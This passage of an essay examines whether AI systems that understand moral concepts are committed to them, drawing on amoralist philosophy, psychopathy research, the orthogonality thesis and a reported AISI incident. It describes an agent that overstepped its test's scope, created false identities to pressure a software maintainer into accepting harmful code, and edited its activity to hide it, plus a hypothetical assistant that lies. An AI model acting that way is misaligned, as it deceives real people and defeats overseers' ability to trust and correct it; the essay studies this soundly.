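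Michael Smith gave a more elaborate reply in *The Moral Problem* (1994). *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* (Strandberg 2024) describes the problem as three claims that are each plausible but seem incompatible: moral judgements express beliefs about objective facts, they motivate people, and beliefs cannot motivate anyone by themselves. Smith's solution is that someone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. This allows for people who are too depressed or weak-willed to act on their judgements. But the amoralist is supposed to be rational, so Smith has to deny that such a person really makes moral judgements.

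Smith compares the amoralist to a woman, blind from birth, who uses a machine to name the colours of things correctly. Many people would say that she hasn't fully mastered colour words, because she has never seen a colour. An externalist can answer that she has mastered them and lacks only the experience, so the comparison doesn't settle the dispute. But it does clarify Smith's claim that the amoralist's deficiency, like the blind woman's, need not appear in how he sorts cases or argues about them.

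Internalists hold that "wrong" licenses an inference from "that would be wrong" to being at least reluctant to do it, so anyone who had fully mastered the concept would have some commitment to avoiding wrongdoing. Internalism is much less plausible for the other social concepts. A confidence trickster knows what a promise is, and at most fails to grasp that breaking one is wrong.

Even if the internalists are right, that should not reassure developers much. An AI that had only the inverted-commas concept of "wrong" could still predict what people will condemn, follow their arguments and mislead them. To learn whether it had the full concept, developers would have to find out whether the concept guided its actions, which is what they wanted to know in the first place.

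### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Psychopaths seem to be real amoralists, because they typically reason normally and know the rules but often break them without guilt. If they turned out not to understand "wrong" properly, this would support Hare and Smith.

Many of the experiments use a task developed by the psychologist Elliot Turiel, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes. Turiel asked children about moral offences, such as hitting another child, and breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to school. By the age of four, most children say that the pyjamas would be fine if the teacher allowed them, but that hitting would be wrong whatever the teacher said.

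In 1995, James Blair gave a version of this task to ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The non-psychopathic offenders answered much as ordinary adults do, while the psychopaths responded the same way to both kinds of offence. Several philosophers concluded that psychopaths lack normal moral concepts. Neil Levy argued that, from their point of view, hurting someone is no more wrong than double-parking.

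However, Blair's psychopaths treated conventions like moral rules, which is the opposite of the mistake Levy's argument would lead us to expect. *Psychopaths and blame* points out that they tended to say no offence would be acceptable, whoever allowed it. This may be because prisoners have a reason to seem reformed, and calling everything wrong is a simple way to do it.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl tested a larger group of 109 offenders in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (2012). They made participants choose between the two categories, which makes it harder to gain anything by calling every offence seriously wrong. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict their performance, although some components of the scores did.

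This doesn't rule out a small deficit. If the true correlation were 0.16, a study of 109 people would miss it about 60 per cent of the time. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies that used other tests, with a total of 4,376 participants. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with choosing to sacrifice one person to save several, which was treated as the unusual answer to such dilemmas, and 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. It therefore accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in either. Even the larger correlation is poor evidence that psychopaths lack a concept, because many moral philosophers would defend the sacrifice on principle.

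Marshall and colleagues also describe a study by Cima and colleagues, in which psychopathic offenders judged such dilemmas much as other people did. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand moral principles but don't care about them. The title of another study, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, states a similar result.

But psychopaths' understanding may not be entirely normal. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that asked some participants whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. If people high in psychopathy only misunderstood society's standards, psychopathy should be related to both sets of answers in the same way. If they understood those standards but rejected them, it should be related only to the personal answers. The results suggested that they partly misunderstood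 society's standards and also had different standards of their own.

The evidence suggests that someone can understand moral norms almost as well as other people do while having very little commitment to them. Hare could reply that these tests measure only inverted-commas judgements, since a prisoner could pass by reporting what other people consider wrong. That is a fair defence of his theory, but it also means that an AI could do well on such tests without being guided by any of the norms it describes.

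### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, such as goals too complicated for a simple system to represent.

People sometimes treat the thesis as a reason to expect AI to have alien concepts, but it is compatible with every AI having all the core social concepts. Suppose a system chooses the action *a* that gives the highest value of

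Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) *U*(*o*),

where the sum covers every possible outcome *o*. *P*(*o* | *a*) is how likely the system thinks that outcome is if it takes the action, and *U*(*o*) is how much it values the outcome. To predict what people will do, it may need concepts such as promise and blame in *P*. The thesis concerns *U*, and designers could in principle change *U* while leaving *P* alone.

Suppose two assistants are deciding what to tell the sister about Saturday's dinner. Both expect her to take a truthful message well 70 per cent of the time and an invented illness well 90 per cent of the time. One assistant values an outcome at 1 if she takes the message well and 0 if she doesn't. It scores the truth at 0.7 and the lie at 0.9, so it lies. The other uses the same values but subtracts 0.5 for deceiving her. It scores the lie at 0.4, so it tells the truth. The two assistants understand the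 sister equally well and differ only in what they value.

A system committed to a norm against deceiving people, such as an honest assistant, needs some concept of deception to count deception against an action. But a system can have that concept without being committed to the norm.

An internalist might object that a system with a full understanding of "wrong" could not have just any goal. Bostrom answers that his thesis is about intelligence in a narrow sense, and that a system might be excellent at prediction and planning but lack whatever else full rationality requires. The inverted-commas concept of "wrong" would be enough for that kind of intelligence.

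The thesis is about what is possible, not which goals training tends to produce. Real networks also don't have separate compartments for *P* and *U*. Sofroniew and colleagues' experiment with desperation showed that what a model has learned about people can affect what it does, so training on human text might produce some human motives along with human concepts.

### Are human motives built in or learned?

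Yudkowsky and Soares think training an AI to imitate people won't give it human motives. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a page in the online supplement to their book, argues that children respond to their upbringing as they do because of how human brains work. The brain is in some way predisposed to learn both cruelty and kindness. An AI has a very different structure and origin, so a little kindness and some lectures on the golden rule would not have the same effect on it. The page's main historical example is the Soviet attempt to create a perfectly selfless "New Soviet Man", which failed because it went against human nature.

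The Soviet example supports only part of this argument. It shows that training can fail when it has to overcome existing drives, but an untrained network has no selfish nature that could reassert itself. The example provides no evidence for the more important claim that nothing in the network guarantees it will become kind.

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes thinks human motives come from innate drives in the brain that work rather like the reward in reinforcement learning. One makes us feel better when others are happy and worse when they suffer. Another makes us want people to think well of us, and eventually lets us take pride in living up to standards even when nobody is watching. He thinks these drives also explain why people absorb their culture, since people want to be like those they admire.

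Byrnes expects a learner without such drives to be indifferent. Most people don't care whether a tree has an odd or even number of leaves, though they could count them, and an AI might learn everything about human suffering and care about it just as little. He is mainly concerned with a future kind of AI that would learn as the brain does, and he wants its designers to build something like our social drives into its reward.

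Byrnes doesn't recommend simply copying human drives, which also include spite and a desire for status. Sympathy alone could go wrong too. An AI that wanted only to increase people's pleasure might keep everyone permanently drugged. He thinks the desire for approval helps prevent this in people, because it leads them to respect others' wishes and take pride in being honest.

Others think people learn most of their morality from their culture. They argue that instincts alone can't explain why moral standards have changed so much since ancient Egypt. A model trained on a culture's writings would have access to most of what people learn from that culture.

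The philosopher Shaun Nichols combines the two ideas. He thinks children learn rules mainly from parents and other people, and that emotions give some of those rules a special status. In one of his experiments, participants read about a dinner guest who spits in his own water before drinking it. They tended to say this would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it, as they would say of hitting someone. Nichols attributed this to disgust. But when Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment, 71 per cent of participants thought the spitting had a bad effect on the other guests. The researchers suggested that people have a built-in prohibition on harming others, which gives rules against harm their special status.

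Whichever explanation is right, a language model could learn from text which rules people think no host can waive, without feeling disgust or having a built-in prohibition. So even if human morality rests on innate drives, a system without those drives could have our moral concepts, though it is much less clear whether it would have our motives.

People who have learned a rule still need some motive to follow it. A language model is different because it acts by producing text, and pre-training has taught it to produce the text people would write. If it is continuing an honest person's letter, it can write an honest sentence without a separate wish to be honest. This is a good reason to think that imitation can produce behaviour that follows human norms, as well as knowledge of them.

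Byrnes largely accepts this about present language models. He thinks they are basically fine, mainly because they learned by imitating people. But he expects reinforcement learning to become a bigger influence on them, and a later kind of AI to do without imitation altogether. He also thinks competition will favour AI systems that are more determined and more willing to bend rules. He therefore disagrees with the cultural view partly over whether motives learned through imitation would survive training that rewards success.

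Human writing also contains many liars and villains that a model can imitate, as the experiments on emergent misalignment showed. Culture can give a model the concept of honesty and many examples of honest people, but something else has to determine whom it imitates. In people this may be innate drives and upbringing, and in today's assistants it is mostly the training after pre-training.

### False identities in a security test

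In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered that agents in one of its evaluations had tried to deceive real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents' task was to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

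AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of Mythos 5's actions, though, were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to get a public software project to accept harmful code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to pressure one of the maintainers. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. The maintainers rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

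The agent was using social concepts with some skill. A false identity is useful only if people believe it belongs to someone, and having several helps because opinions that seem independent carry more weight than one person's. The pressure also depended on the maintainer's role, which carried the authority to accept the code. The agent's change of story after a challenge is better evidence of understanding than its initial plan, which it could have taken from descriptions of earlier attacks. But Hart's observer, who thinks only about the risk of punishment, could also have known when to cover his tracks. So the attempt to hide the activity suggests that the agent expected people to object, but doesn't show that it understood their objection.

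The case is less clear about commitment, because the agent may not have known that the people were real. AISI says the evidence on this is mixed, and Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a similar statement from its technical report. Several explanations fit what happened.

| What the agent may have been doing | What it understood | Its commitment to honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving people it took to be real | How to mislead them, and probably that they would object | Little or none in this situation |
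| Deceiving people it took to be real, despite some reluctance | The same | Some, but less than its drive to finish the task |
| Playing a part in what it took to be a simulation | Deception, but not its own situation | Unknown, since bluffing in a game isn't dishonest |
| Following a familiar method of attack | Perhaps only which messages tend to work | Unknown, if it never saw its messages as deceptive |

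If the agent knew that the people were real, this is a clear example of a system that understood deception well yet was not sufficiently guided by the norm against it. But a single failure would not prove that it had no commitment to that norm. Philosophers on both sides of the debate about amoralists accept that a person can be sincerely moved by a moral judgement and still act against it because she wants something else more.

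Something similar may have happened here, because the task was hard. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope. But AISI reports that this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since in some runs the agent went beyond the scope even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

The published account comes from AISI itself, which declined Scientific American's requests for an interview. AISI plans to work on an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models. It warns that a small number of events under unusual conditions can't show how often models would behave this way elsewhere.

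### From understanding an instruction to obeying it

AISI had not explicitly told the agent to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. An employer doesn't normally have to tell a new employee not to invent colleagues who support his proposals. The employee already knows that he shouldn't, and the employer relies on him to act accordingly. If an AI understands the norm but isn't committed to it, she can't rely on it to act on that understanding.

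Shared concepts would still make the problem much easier. AISI could tell the next agent not to deceive anyone outside the test, and the agent could apply this to messages nobody at AISI had anticipated. In training, developers could also reward the agent for noticing when a plan would deceive someone and choosing another. But whether the agent follows the instruction depends on what its training has led it to pursue.

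The understanding that lets an assistant follow the instruction also makes it better at deceiving people. If it falsely tells the sister that her brother is ill, she might ask which doctor he saw and offer to bring him soup. To maintain the lie, the assistant has to work out what she now believes and what would make her suspicious. It needs the same understanding to notice and correct a true but incomplete message that would mislead her, which is another reason not to filter deception out of the training data.

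Mastery of a norm also makes commitment to it harder to test, because an assistant that knows what its examiners consider honest can give the right answers in an interview, much as Blair's prisoners may have tried to do. A better test would use the connection philosophers find between judgement and motivation in ordinary people. Researchers could vary whether a message would deceive the sister and, separately, whether anyone would find out. For example, if she and her brother had agreed to exchange absurd excuses as a joke, an invented illness would not deceive her. An assistant committed to honesty should change its behaviour when the excuse is no longer deceptive, whether or not anyone would find out, while one that only wants to avoid trouble should respond mainly to the risk of discovery.

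This test works only if the assistant believes what the researchers tell it about the risk, and models sometimes recognise that a situation is artificial. A good result would therefore be evidence of commitment, but not enough to justify giving the assistant unlimited freedom to act. AISI now recommends that evaluators limit in advance what a capable model could do, on the assumption that it may go beyond its task.
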